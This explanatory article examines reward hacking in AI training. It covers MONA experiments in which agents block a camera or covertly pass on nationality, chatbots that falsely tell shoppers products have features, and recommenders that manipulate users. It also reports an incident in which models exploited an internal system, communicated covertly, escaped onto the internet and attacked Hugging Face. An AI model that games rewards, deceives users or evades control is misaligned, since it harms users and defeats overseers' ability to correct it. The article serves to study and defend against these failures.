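| Training | Exploited the camera | Behaved as intended | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| PPO with MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These figures confirm what the original data contain, but they don't come from new training runs.

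Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA worked here only by steering the agent away from discovering the exploit. They started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training it with MONA to behave as intended took about as many steps as training a new agent from scratch, so MONA also removes the reward for an exploit that the agent already knows.

This test is unusually favourable because the researchers calculated the accurate approval from the true reward, and a developer who had the true reward could simply train on it. The runs with noisy approval are a better guide to practice, though random noise is still less of a problem than a real overseer's mistakes, which tend to favour particular kinds of behaviour.

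### Why approval must not depend on outcomes

Judging every action in advance takes a lot of work, so a developer might prefer to let another model finish the task and use the result as the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen model made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent's own later decisions no longer affected the reward for its summary.

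The exploit came back, with the agent again covertly passing on nationality and the frozen model using it without being trained to. Changing the nationality in the applications again changed the decisions. A summary now earned approval for the result it produced, whether or not an overseer would have seen anything useful in it. Freezing the second model prevented the two from adapting to each other, but the agent could still learn how to influence the second model.

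The ordinary agent's exploit had started the same way. When the researchers gave its early summaries to a frozen decision-maker, the decision-maker earned almost as much reward as the agent. Later, the agent's summaries became better suited to its own decisions, and the frozen decision-maker did worse. By the end of training, about half of the agent's reward depended on the agent making the decision itself. The same was true of the MONA agent, which had written neutral summaries and legitimately learned to make better decisions.

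This result counts against several easy ways of scoring steps. In *Math-Shepherd* (2024), for example, Peiyi Wang and colleagues labelled a reasoning step by whether a model could reach the right answer from it. Farquhar and colleagues say such labels cannot serve as approval because they depend on outcomes. Hindsight feedback, in which the overseer sees a simulated result before giving a rating, makes multi-step exploits possible again for the same reason.

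Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, listed here from roughly the safest to the least safe.

| What the overseer does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally and judges whether the action would help | The agent can learn only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent can make an action look more useful than it is |
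| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a market where people bet on results | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that an exploit will produce it |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward | The agent can steer the overseer into completing an exploit unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any exploit that works in the simulator earns approval |
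| Lets the agent finish in reality | The incentives are the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" argues that the overseer's prediction of an action's usefulness will often be the best basis for approval, because judging a plan is easier than devising one. Its main experiments with language models used this kind of approval. The paper supports this preference mostly by argument. In the loan task, approval based on a rating of the summary prevented the exploit, while approval based on a frozen policy's result did not, but the paper leaves a comparison of all the options to later work.

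Whichever method a developer chooses, the overseer can spend far longer on a judgement during training than would be practical in live use. The agent can also explain its action before the overseer rates it, which can reveal the value of an unfamiliar plan but gives the agent another opportunity to mislead the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues also advise making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and that no single step can do unacceptable harm. For an agent that writes software, one command may be easy to judge, while a finished program of 10,000 lines may be nearly impossible. If the whole program counts as one step, any exploit inside it is a single-step exploit, which MONA does not help prevent.

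### Learning the approval from examples

Real overseers make systematic mistakes, and at the scale of modern training most approval would have to come from a learned model. Heath tested learned approval in the camera gridworld with two simple classifiers trained on sampled moves. One estimates the probability that a move belongs to the intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it belongs to the exploit. The approval is the first probability minus the second, so a move with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 gets an approval of 0.5.

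In the best run with learned approval, the agent never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under accurate approval. In the other runs with learned approval, the agent also failed far more often than it exploited the camera.

Too little training may explain both numbers. Heath trained agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, while the original runs lasted about a million. The best run had 1,536 steps, enough for only about 30 full-length episodes. Its average true return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 an agent gets for moving around until time runs out. An agent that rarely delivers one box has little chance to discover that it can block the camera and deliver two. Longer training might produce a competent agent, or it might bring the exploit back. Most settings also had only one run, so luck may have affected the results.

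A useful comparison would be an agent given ordinary training for the same number of steps. If that agent didn't exploit the camera either, the absence of exploits would not be evidence for learned approval.

The classifiers also depend on knowing what the exploit looks like, because one of them learns from moves that led to it. If nobody had found the exploit, a developer would have no such moves to train on and would have to learn approval from judgements of usefulness alone. This matters because MONA's main attraction is that the overseer can miss an exploit without rewarding it.

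### Objections to short-sighted training

Richard Ngo, whose 2020 critique Farquhar and colleagues cite, pointed out that training an agent one step at a time doesn't stop it from thinking further ahead. If approval reflects how useful an action will be in the long run, an agent can earn more approval by working out the action's long-run consequences. Training may therefore produce a model that plans as far ahead as an ordinarily trained one and could use this ability for other ends.

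Farquhar and colleagues accept that this can happen. They claim only that MONA removes the reward for multi-step exploits. A model might still pursue them because of dispositions it already has, for instance from earlier training.

Ngo also argued that approval is not inherently safer than reward, because every approval function has an equivalent reward function:

equivalent reward = approval of this action − γ · (highest approval available in the next state)

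If an action has an approval of 8 and the best action in the next state has an approval of 10, the equivalent reward at γ = 0.9 is 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. An agent that maximised these rewards over the long run would choose the same actions as one that maximised approval at each step. If either approval or the equivalent reward encourages something dangerous, the other does too.

The mathematics is right, but developers would almost never write such a reward. They normally reward results, such as a program that passes its tests, so every plan that produces the result gets credit, including plans nobody foresaw. With approval, a plan gets credit only if the overseer can see its value. The boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race would have earned little approval from a person judging whether each turn helped it win.

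A more serious difficulty is how much the overseer has to know. When an agent sends an email, ordinary training can base the reward on the reply, while an overseer under MONA has to predict whether the email will help. A task with 200 tool calls needs 200 such judgements instead of one check at the end. If the agent becomes more skilled than its overseer, it will find good actions whose value the overseer can't see, and training will not reinforce them. For example, human experts would probably not have approved of AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol.

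Ngo doubted that an overseer could be good enough to train a capable agent and still be hard to manipulate. An overseer who imagines an agent's plan in detail may find it persuasive for the wrong reasons, but one who can't imagine the details can't reward honest plans that depend on them, such as making a part months before a machine needs it. MONA works only when the overseer can follow useful plans without being fooled by harmful ones. That was easy in the coding task, because a correct test is obviously helpful. The experiments don't show whether an overseer can still do this when the agent understands the work better.

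#### How artificial the environments are

Farquhar and colleagues designed all three environments to produce multi-step exploits. The language-model tasks had only two turns, and the longer task was a small grid with a known exploit. Real loan data would not make nationality a perfect predictor, and developers don't normally ask a model to program badly. These choices allowed the researchers to measure the true reward, which is rarely possible in practice. In the coding task, ordinary training produced the exploit even without the prompt to program badly, and MONA still didn't, though the MONA agent had nothing new to learn in that case.

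The researchers also report an environment that didn't work. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and expected MONA, which trained on one auction at a time, to prevent this. The ordinary agents tried several ways of colluding, which earned more reward, but the agents always returned to bidding up to their limits. The MONA agents also bid up to their limits. The researchers suspect a problem with the training set-up.

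The auction result shows that a multi-step exploit can be profitable and still not develop during training. In that case, shortening the horizon with MONA adds the need for an overseer without preventing anything.

#### How MONA differs from existing feedback

MONA closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chat assistants with a reward model. Raters judge each response without seeing how the conversation continues, so if a whole response counts as one step, RLHF already trains the model on short-term approval. The two methods differ more for agents, which developers often train on the final result of a long task. Under MONA, the overseer judges each step separately, and developers can add immediate rewards, such as one for whether a program runs.

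Process supervision, which scores each step of a solution, also resembles MONA, but it usually gives early steps credit for later scores too. The ordinary agents in the coding and loan tasks received a score for every turn and still learned the exploits. MONA prevented the exploits by not passing later rewards back to earlier turns.

MONA also shares the weaknesses of these methods. Raters who favour flattery will still approve of it under MONA. To stop an agent like the film editor that kept inspecting its footage, an overseer would have to notice the repetition in the history so far and stop approving further inspections.

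### Whether developers should use it now

When Farquhar and colleagues published MONA in 2025, they advised against using it on the systems of that time, calling it "probably unnecessary". They reasoned that reward hacking could do only limited harm and that developers could usually find an exploit and correct the reward. They recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't accept even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it.

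The case for relying on detection has since weakened. Rogero reported in September 2026 that exploits now involve more steps and often look deliberate. In one incident, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first using it to exchange messages and later gaining administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July. It fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. They then broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

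An exploit of this kind takes many steps, so a shorter horizon could in principle remove the reward for setting it up. But the tasks in the published MONA experiments are much shorter and easier than such work, and the results leave open whether an overseer could judge each step well enough to train a useful agent. As countermeasures, Rogero discusses tests that are harder to exploit, monitoring of models' written reasoning, and inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that exploiting the reward is allowed, so that doing it doesn't teach the model to disobey. Rogero doesn't include MONA among these countermeasures, and no developer appears to have reported using it for a deployed model.

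A developer could use an overseer's approval first for the parts of a task that affect how later work is rewarded, such as writing tests or summarising evidence. An overseer can often judge these parts without seeing the final result. Basing their reward only on that judgement would remove the reward for making later work look better than it is, while the rest of the task could keep its longer horizon.

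## Exploits that a shorter horizon leaves in place or makes worse

A flawed reward model can cause overoptimization even without planning over time. The clearest example is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest. If a whole response counts as one step, the horizon is already as short as it can be. With enough samples, the chosen responses still get worse while their scores keep rising.

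### Overoptimization in a single choice

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made the best-known measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then chose responses by proxy score and checked their gold scores.

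They measured how far selection had moved the output away from the original model with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

With d as the square root of this number, and the original model's average score set to 0, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d · (α − β · d)

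α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Both depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The table shows the curve for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.3.

| Responses per prompt (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
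| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

At about 180,000 responses, the gold score would return to 0, no better than taking the first response. The proxy score rises throughout, because the best of a larger sample scores higher on average. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

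Reinforcement learning with PPO produced a similar rise and fall, with ln d in place of the second d in the formula. It moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for the same gain. But the two methods looked alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. PPO, which makes thousands of updates, therefore overoptimized in much the same way as best-of-n, which chooses once. Both methods were tested on single responses, so the comparison is not evidence about exploits that span several turns.

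Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings. These measures improve the reward or limit how hard training optimises it, without changing the horizon. The experiment probably understates the problem because it leaves out any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want.

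#### Measurements with newer reward models

Better reward models have not removed the effect. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models from the top of a recent benchmark to score 10,000 stored responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. The problems were in mathematics and programming, and the models that generated the responses included older ones such as Pythia-12B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In some settings accuracy kept rising with n, while in others it levelled off, or rose and then fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K.

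Yano and colleagues explain this as a contest between extremes. Best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few samples, the averages decide the contest, and correct answers usually have the higher average. With many samples, rare high scores decide it. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the wrong answers have the larger spread, a wrong answer eventually wins. The turning point is roughly

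n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 1.5 points higher than wrong answers' scores. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, accuracy starts to fall at around 90 samples. If it is 1.6, accuracy starts to fall at 23 samples, and if it is 1.25, at about 65 million. A reward model can therefore rank typical answers well and still fail under heavy selection because a few wrong answers get very high scores. In the data, correct answers had the higher average in 89% of cases, but wrong answers' scores often had the larger spread.

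The formula also gives a way to stop sampling early without knowing which answers are correct. With the reward model most prone to this problem, stopping early improved accuracy on the affected datasets and used fewer samples. It didn't improve accuracy on datasets where more samples kept helping.

Best-of-n sampling doesn't update the model, but findings about it are relevant to training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites proofs that best-of-n approaches the result of reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence, and that a large enough n always leads to reward hacking. A developer who sees overoptimization when training on single responses can't shorten the horizon any further.

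### Why flattery survives at every discount factor

Sycophancy is the most familiar exploit of this kind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that raters compare responses after reading them. Training therefore rewards whatever in a response has already persuaded the rater, including flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts.

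Because the reward for agreeing with a mistake arrives at once, no discount factor removes it. Sometimes a later reward depends on the choice too. Suppose agreeing earns 1 point more than correcting the mistake, but the user discovers it three turns later and gives that turn 2 points less. Agreeing then changes the return by

1 − 2γ³

At γ = 1 this is −1, so training favours the correction. Below γ = 0.79 it is positive, so training favours flattery. In this case, shortening the horizon brings back an exploit that the long horizon had been preventing.

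### Advice that pleases users and serves them badly

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied advice whose harms appear only after the conversation. They trained chatbots to help users choose products, restaurants or online courses. Each conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full list of features, but the user had to ask about them. A user might need a television with 8K resolution and rely on the chatbot to find out which ones had it.

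The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, decided what to buy and picked which of two conversations gave better service. Each task had 10,000 of these comparisons for training. True utility was 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so a user who paid $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 had a utility of 0.8.

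In the ordinary version, the evaluator judged the chatbot straight after the conversation. During training, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. One chatbot learned to tell a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In the other version, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the evaluator judged the chatbot only after seeing a model's simulation of what happened after the decision, such as the buyer finding that the television lacked 8K. The chatbot trained this way told the customer that none of the options had 8K.

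The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, trained with PPO. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

| When the evaluator judged the chatbot | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own base model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Users with the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. Even a weak simulator made the advice useful on average, though 0.12 and 0.18 are still far from the maximum.

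Liang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They then tested the models with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios, with half the participants using each version.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
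| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, so a developer who asked users only at the end of a conversation would have found nothing wrong. The training also had a small effect outside shopping. On a benchmark that measures how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, the base model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate feedback scored 0.700, and the model trained on simulated hindsight scored 0.667.

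A theorem in the paper concerns how much of the future the evaluator needs to see. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the part still missing from a comparison is at most

γ^(N+1) · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1−γ)

Here γ describes how much the user cares about later consequences. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for an evaluator who sees no consequences, 3.1 for one who sees 10 steps of them and 0.05 for one who sees 50. The theorem assumes that the evaluator judges by what the user really wants, and seeing more steps can't correct an evaluator who misjudges the outcome itself.

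### Whether feedback should wait for the outcome

These results seem to contradict the advice behind MONA. Farquhar and colleagues want the overseer to judge each action without seeing its result, because an agent can otherwise gain by steering what happens later. In their loan task, an exploit returned once approval depended on a frozen model's decision. Liang and colleagues want the evaluator to see the result, since a chatbot judged without it can gain by making the future sound better than it will be.

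The two recommendations protect against different exploits, as these illustrative scores show.

| Action | Score before the outcome | Score after the outcome | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A false claim that makes a product sound better | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| An ordinary-looking step that sets up an undeserved good result | 6 | 9 | 2 |

Judging before the outcome favours the false claim, while judging afterwards favours the set-up. A developer could use the lower of the two scores. Honest advice and the set-up would then each score 6 and the false claim would score 1, so neither exploit would beat honest advice. But honest advice sometimes turns out badly through chance, which would lower its average score, while a set-up that guarantees a good result would still score 6. Neither paper tests this combination.

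The choice depends on which judgement is easier to corrupt. In the shopping task, the chatbot could easily manipulate the user's expectations but couldn't change the outcome, since a television either had 8K or didn't. In the loan task, the measure of success was itself wrong because it rewarded decisions based on nationality, so showing an overseer more of those results would have made the approval worse.

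Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot cannot distort their simulated outcomes because the simulator can work without seeing what the chatbot told the user. This protects the facts about the product, but the chatbot still directly influences the user's decision. The agent in the loan task exploited the same kind of channel of influence. Simulated hindsight could therefore reward a chatbot for steering users towards choices that the evaluator overrates.

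In the shopping task, a simpler remedy may be to give the product list to the overseer, who could then reject the false claim at once without a simulated purchase. This would fit MONA's rule and remove the exploit, but it works only when someone can check the relevant facts at the time. The effects of a training plan or a career change may take months to appear, so an overseer would have to predict them or wait.

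### How the horizon changes incentives to influence people

Chatbots and recommender systems can also change what people want, which changes how people rate them later. Some researchers had recommended short optimization horizons to prevent this manipulation, while others had recommended long ones. Carroll and colleagues reconciled these views by analysing how the horizon affects the incentive to influence people. They showed that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, gives slow influence time to raise the reward, and brings the later downsides of influence into the calculation.

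Some influence takes many steps. If changing a person's political views takes 50 conversations, a system trained on episodes of 10 conversations can't complete the change within an episode, so training never rewards it for doing so. Shortening the horizon removes this kind of influence altogether, though a discount factor or a moving window protects less against it, as with other multi-step exploits.

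Other influence is possible immediately but lowers reward at first, and a shorter horizon helps here because it excludes the later gains. In one example, a system can leave a user called Bob alone, which he rates at 10 points per step, or expose him to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. Over two steps, leaving him alone yields 20 points and influencing him yields 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100. If the interaction continues indefinitely, influencing him yields more than leaving him alone at any discount factor γ above 0.55.

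#### Clickbait and habit-forming content

Clickbait has the opposite timing. It earns engagement immediately, then disappoints users and reduces their trust. Suppose an ordinary news article earns 5 points of engagement on every visit. Clickbait earns 8, but the disappointed user gives only 1 point on the next visit before returning to normal. Compared with ordinary news, showing clickbait once changes the return by

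3 − 4γ

This is positive when γ is below 0.75, so a short-sighted system shows clickbait and a more far-sighted one doesn't. If the horizon is truncated instead, a system that looks one visit ahead shows clickbait and one that looks two visits ahead shows news. If training treats the tenth visit as the end of the episode, even a system that looks ahead to the end will show clickbait on that visit, because the resulting loss would come on the eleventh visit.

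A developer might therefore lengthen the horizon. But suppose the system can also build a viewing habit, which earns 4 points per visit for the first ten visits and 9 on every visit after that. The habit's advantage over ordinary news is (5γ¹⁰ − 1)/(1−γ), which is positive when γ is above about 0.85.

| γ | Advantage of showing clickbait once | Advantage of building a habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 |
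| 0.5 | 1 | −2.0 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | −2.3 |
| 0.9 | −0.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | −0.96 | 352 |

When γ is between 0.75 and 0.85, neither exploit is worthwhile for the agent. If the habit took only five visits to build, that exploit would be worthwhile at any γ above 0.72, and the agent would have an incentive to use at least one of the two at every γ. There may be no safe value of γ, as there may be none when an exploit yields reward sooner than a useful project does.

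Shortening the horizon can also create an incentive to influence people that a longer horizon didn't. In a task constructed by Carroll and colleagues, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing a person loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence beats doing nothing only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Over 20 steps it totals −11 points, against 20 for doing nothing, but over 10 steps it totals 24, against 10 for doing nothing.

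#### What happens at very long horizons

Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem about long horizons in predictable environments where a person has two possible sets of preferences and, once influenced, never changes back. If the system can earn more reward per step in the long run after influencing the person than it ever could otherwise, then every optimal policy includes the influence when the horizon is long enough.

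A longer horizon can favour changing someone because the loss of reward occurs once, while the gain recurs. If influencing a person loses 1,000 points and then earns 1 extra point on each step, the gain exceeds the loss after just over 1,000 further steps. No fixed penalty for manipulation is large enough to prevent this at every horizon. The theorem doesn't imply that short horizons are safe, since clickbait earns reward even at the shortest horizon. It also depends on scoring each step by the person's preferences at that moment, which is roughly what a system does when it maximises engagement.

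#### What YouTube's tests measured

The clickbait example has a real counterpart at YouTube. Carroll and colleagues, citing 2019 work by Chen, write that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that the test succeeded. However, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the main measure for YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender in 2019 was the time users spent watching videos.

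*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes another live test on YouTube. The existing system chose videos for their immediate predicted engagement. The new one maximised total engagement over a fixed number of days, with a discount that depended on the time between visits. The two systems' goals differed only in their horizon.

More watching over several days could mean that users met less clickbait or had formed a stronger habit. Watch time can't distinguish the two, so YouTube's experience is evidence that longer horizons increase engagement, but only weak evidence that they serve users better. The same problem affects newer goals. A 2022 paper listed on Google Research's *Minmin Chen* page describes a shift from short-term engagement towards long-term user experience, measured by whether users come back, which a habit would also make them do. The paper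 notes that return visits are also harder to optimise because they are rare and noisy.

Longer horizons seem to improve the metrics that recommender systems optimize. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), a recommender trained on the discounted reward of a whole session beat systems trained to predict good individual choices. The comparison used estimates from recorded behaviour and a model of user feedback, so any error in that model affects the result.

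### Expected effects by type of exploit

The table below lists the predicted effect of a shorter horizon on an exploit, depending on how the exploit earns its reward. These predictions apply when the shorter horizon excludes later rewards, which it would not do with bootstrapping.

| Type of exploit | Example | Expected effect of a shorter horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One action earns undeserved reward and has no later cost | Mentioning goblins, or agreeing with a mistake that the user never discovers | None |
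| One action earns undeserved reward, but later rewards reflect its cost | Clickbait, or flattery that the user later sees through | Worse, once the cost falls outside the horizon |
| One action misleads the overseer who approves it | Presenting a harmful step as useful | None |
| An action earns undeserved reward each time the agent repeats it | Inspecting the same film footage again | None |
| A loop postpones the end of a task so that rewards continue | Circling a grid to collect praise | Weaker, because future praise counts for less |
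| Several steps earn reward later than honest work does | Writing easy tests so that a useless program passes them | Removed, if the horizon still covers the honest work |
| Several steps earn reward sooner than honest work does | Copying a grader's stored answers instead of processing a log | Worse under discounting |
| Influence has an early cost and a lasting gain | Building a viewing habit | Removed, unless developers later select models by long-run engagement |
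| Influence pays only at intermediate horizons | The task in which influence pays from 6 to 15 steps | Better or worse, depending on the starting point |

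## Measuring exploitation and lost capability together

Whether a shorter horizon weakens an exploit depends on when the exploit earns its reward, which a developer can't know for undiscovered exploits. A developer can instead train the same model at several horizons and measure the results. The test has to measure both exploitation and ability, because a model that has learned very little also has few ways to cheat.

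### Setting up the test

All runs should start from the same checkpoint and use the same tasks, reward model and settings, so that only the horizon differs. One of the horizons tested should be the one the developer would otherwise use. Each horizon needs several runs with different random seeds, because an exploit may appear in one run but not in another. If an exploit appears in one training run in five, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all lack it, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

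At regular checkpoints, the developer records the proxy reward, the true reward, and the shares of episodes in which the agent does the task as intended, exploits the proxy reward, or fails. The true reward has to come from a judge that is not used in training and makes different mistakes from the reward model. For programming tasks, held-out tests like those in *SpecBench* can serve as this judge.

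The proxy reward also needs a common scale, because the return used in training changes with γ even when behaviour doesn't. An agent that earns 1 point per step for 100 steps has a return of 100 at γ = 1, 63 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9. The developer should therefore score every run with the task's own discount factor.

Scoring agents with the wrong discount factor can reverse their ranking. In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to visit 15 zones, each with its own deadline, within 2,000 steps. They trained one agent with γ = 0.99 and another, using a modified algorithm, with γ = 1. The first agent scored higher when rewards were discounted at γ = 0.99 (1.12 to 0.67), but lower on total reward, the actual goal (14.15 to 16.19).

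### Comparing runs at the same point

A shorter horizon can appear to reduce exploitation when it only slows training. The invented figures below illustrate this. Distance is the KL divergence from the starting model.

| Updates | Long horizon: proxy | Long horizon: true | Long horizon: distance | Short horizon: proxy | Short horizon: true | Short horizon: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
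| 200 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 3 |
| 400 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 5 |
| 600 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 25 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 12 |

After 600 updates, the short-horizon run has a true reward of 0.58 and the long-horizon run has 0.45. But both runs have a true reward of 0.58 when they are compared at a proxy reward of 0.65 or at a distance of 12. The developer could have stopped the long-horizon run after 400 updates and had an equally good model with a third less compute.

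If the shorter horizon had removed an exploit, the short-horizon run would have a higher true reward at the same proxy reward, say 0.63 instead of 0.58, and its true reward would stay high as training continued. The developer should compare the runs at equal proxy gain, at equal distance and at equal compute, since each comparison can mislead by itself.

Comparing two runs at equal proxy gain works only up to the highest gain that both reach. If the top scores can only be reached by exploiting the reward model, a run that doesn't exploit it will never reach them, and the most informative part of the long-horizon curve will have no counterpart in the other run.

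Distance shows how much a model has changed but not what has changed. To go from cheating in 1 episode out of 100 to cheating in every episode, a model must move at least ln 100, or about 4.6. Harmless changes of style also add to the distance. So do longer episodes, because the distance is summed over tokens. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so equal distance doesn't guarantee equal optimisation when the methods differ.

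A comparison at equal compute has to count all the compute the method needs. Short rollouts take little compute to generate, but an overseer that approves each of 200 tool calls may use more than the agent does.

### When zero exploits means little

The exploitation rate is hard to interpret without the success rate. Heath's agent with learned approval never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

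Even a competent agent that shows no exploits in a sample may still exploit the reward occasionally. If it does so in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of seeing no exploits in 200 independent episodes is (1−p)²⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% at p = 1.5%, so 0 exploits in 200 episodes is compatible with any rate up to about 1.5%. At that rate, a million episodes would contain about 15,000 exploits. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without an exploit.

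If the agent earned reward in only 20 of the 200 episodes, the other 180 provide little evidence about how it earns reward. If none of those 20 contains an exploit, the exploit rate could still be as high as 14%. The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every exploit. If it catches only half of them and detects none in 200 episodes, the true rate could still be about 3%.

A difference in exploitation between two horizons can also be due to chance. Suppose the long-horizon agent exploits the reward in 4 of 200 episodes and the short-horizon agent in none. If the horizon made no difference, all four exploits would still come from the long-horizon agent about 6% of the time.

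### Measuring the drop in true reward

Counting exploits requires someone to recognise them. A drop in true reward can reveal overoptimization even when nobody knows which behaviour caused it. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure it with the normalised drop height. They rescale the true reward so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then calculate

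drop = highest true reward at any level of optimisation − true reward at full optimisation

If the invented figures above are on this scale, the drop is 0.58 − 0.45 = 0.13 for the long-horizon run and 0 for the short-horizon run. An agent that never gets above 0.2 can also have a drop of 0, so any report should give the peak alongside the drop. Nobody knows the best and worst possible scores for a language model, so a developer could instead set 0 at the starting model's score and 1 at an expert's.

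Karwowski and colleagues applied the measure to small environments that a computer can solve exactly, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision processes. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, built a series of proxies at different distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy more and more strongly. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

They also varied γ, in random environments with 8 to 64 states. The average drop followed the line

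drop = 0.003 + 0.007 · γ

It therefore rose from 0.003 for a fully myopic agent to 0.010 for one that doesn't discount. The trend is too consistent to be chance, but the discount factor γ explains at most 1% of the variation between experiments, while the distance between the proxy and the true reward explains 8%.

Karwowski and colleagues conclude that overoptimization is less severe in myopic agents, but they treated γ as part of the environment and applied it to both the true reward and the proxy. An agent with γ = 0.5 was judged almost entirely on the next few rewards, so it lost almost nothing by ignoring later ones. A developer who lowers γ only in training still cares about those later rewards. Testing that case requires varying the training γ while holding the evaluation γ fixed, as in the comparison of the two robot agents.

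#### Early stopping as the alternative to beat

The same paper gives a geometric reason why true reward can rise before it falls. Each policy corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the achievable lists form a solid with flat faces. Optimisation moves in a straight line towards higher proxy reward until it reaches a face, then has to move along that face, possibly in a direction that lowers the true reward.

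Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop. They end training once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below a threshold, which depends on how far the proxy could be from the true reward. If the limit on that error is correct, the rule provably prevents any drop in true reward, and no drop occurred in any experiment. Stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type of environment.

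Early stopping doesn't require changing the horizon, so it is the natural baseline. A shorter horizon is justified only if it achieves a higher true reward than the best checkpoint of the long-horizon run.

### Sudden drops as agents become more capable

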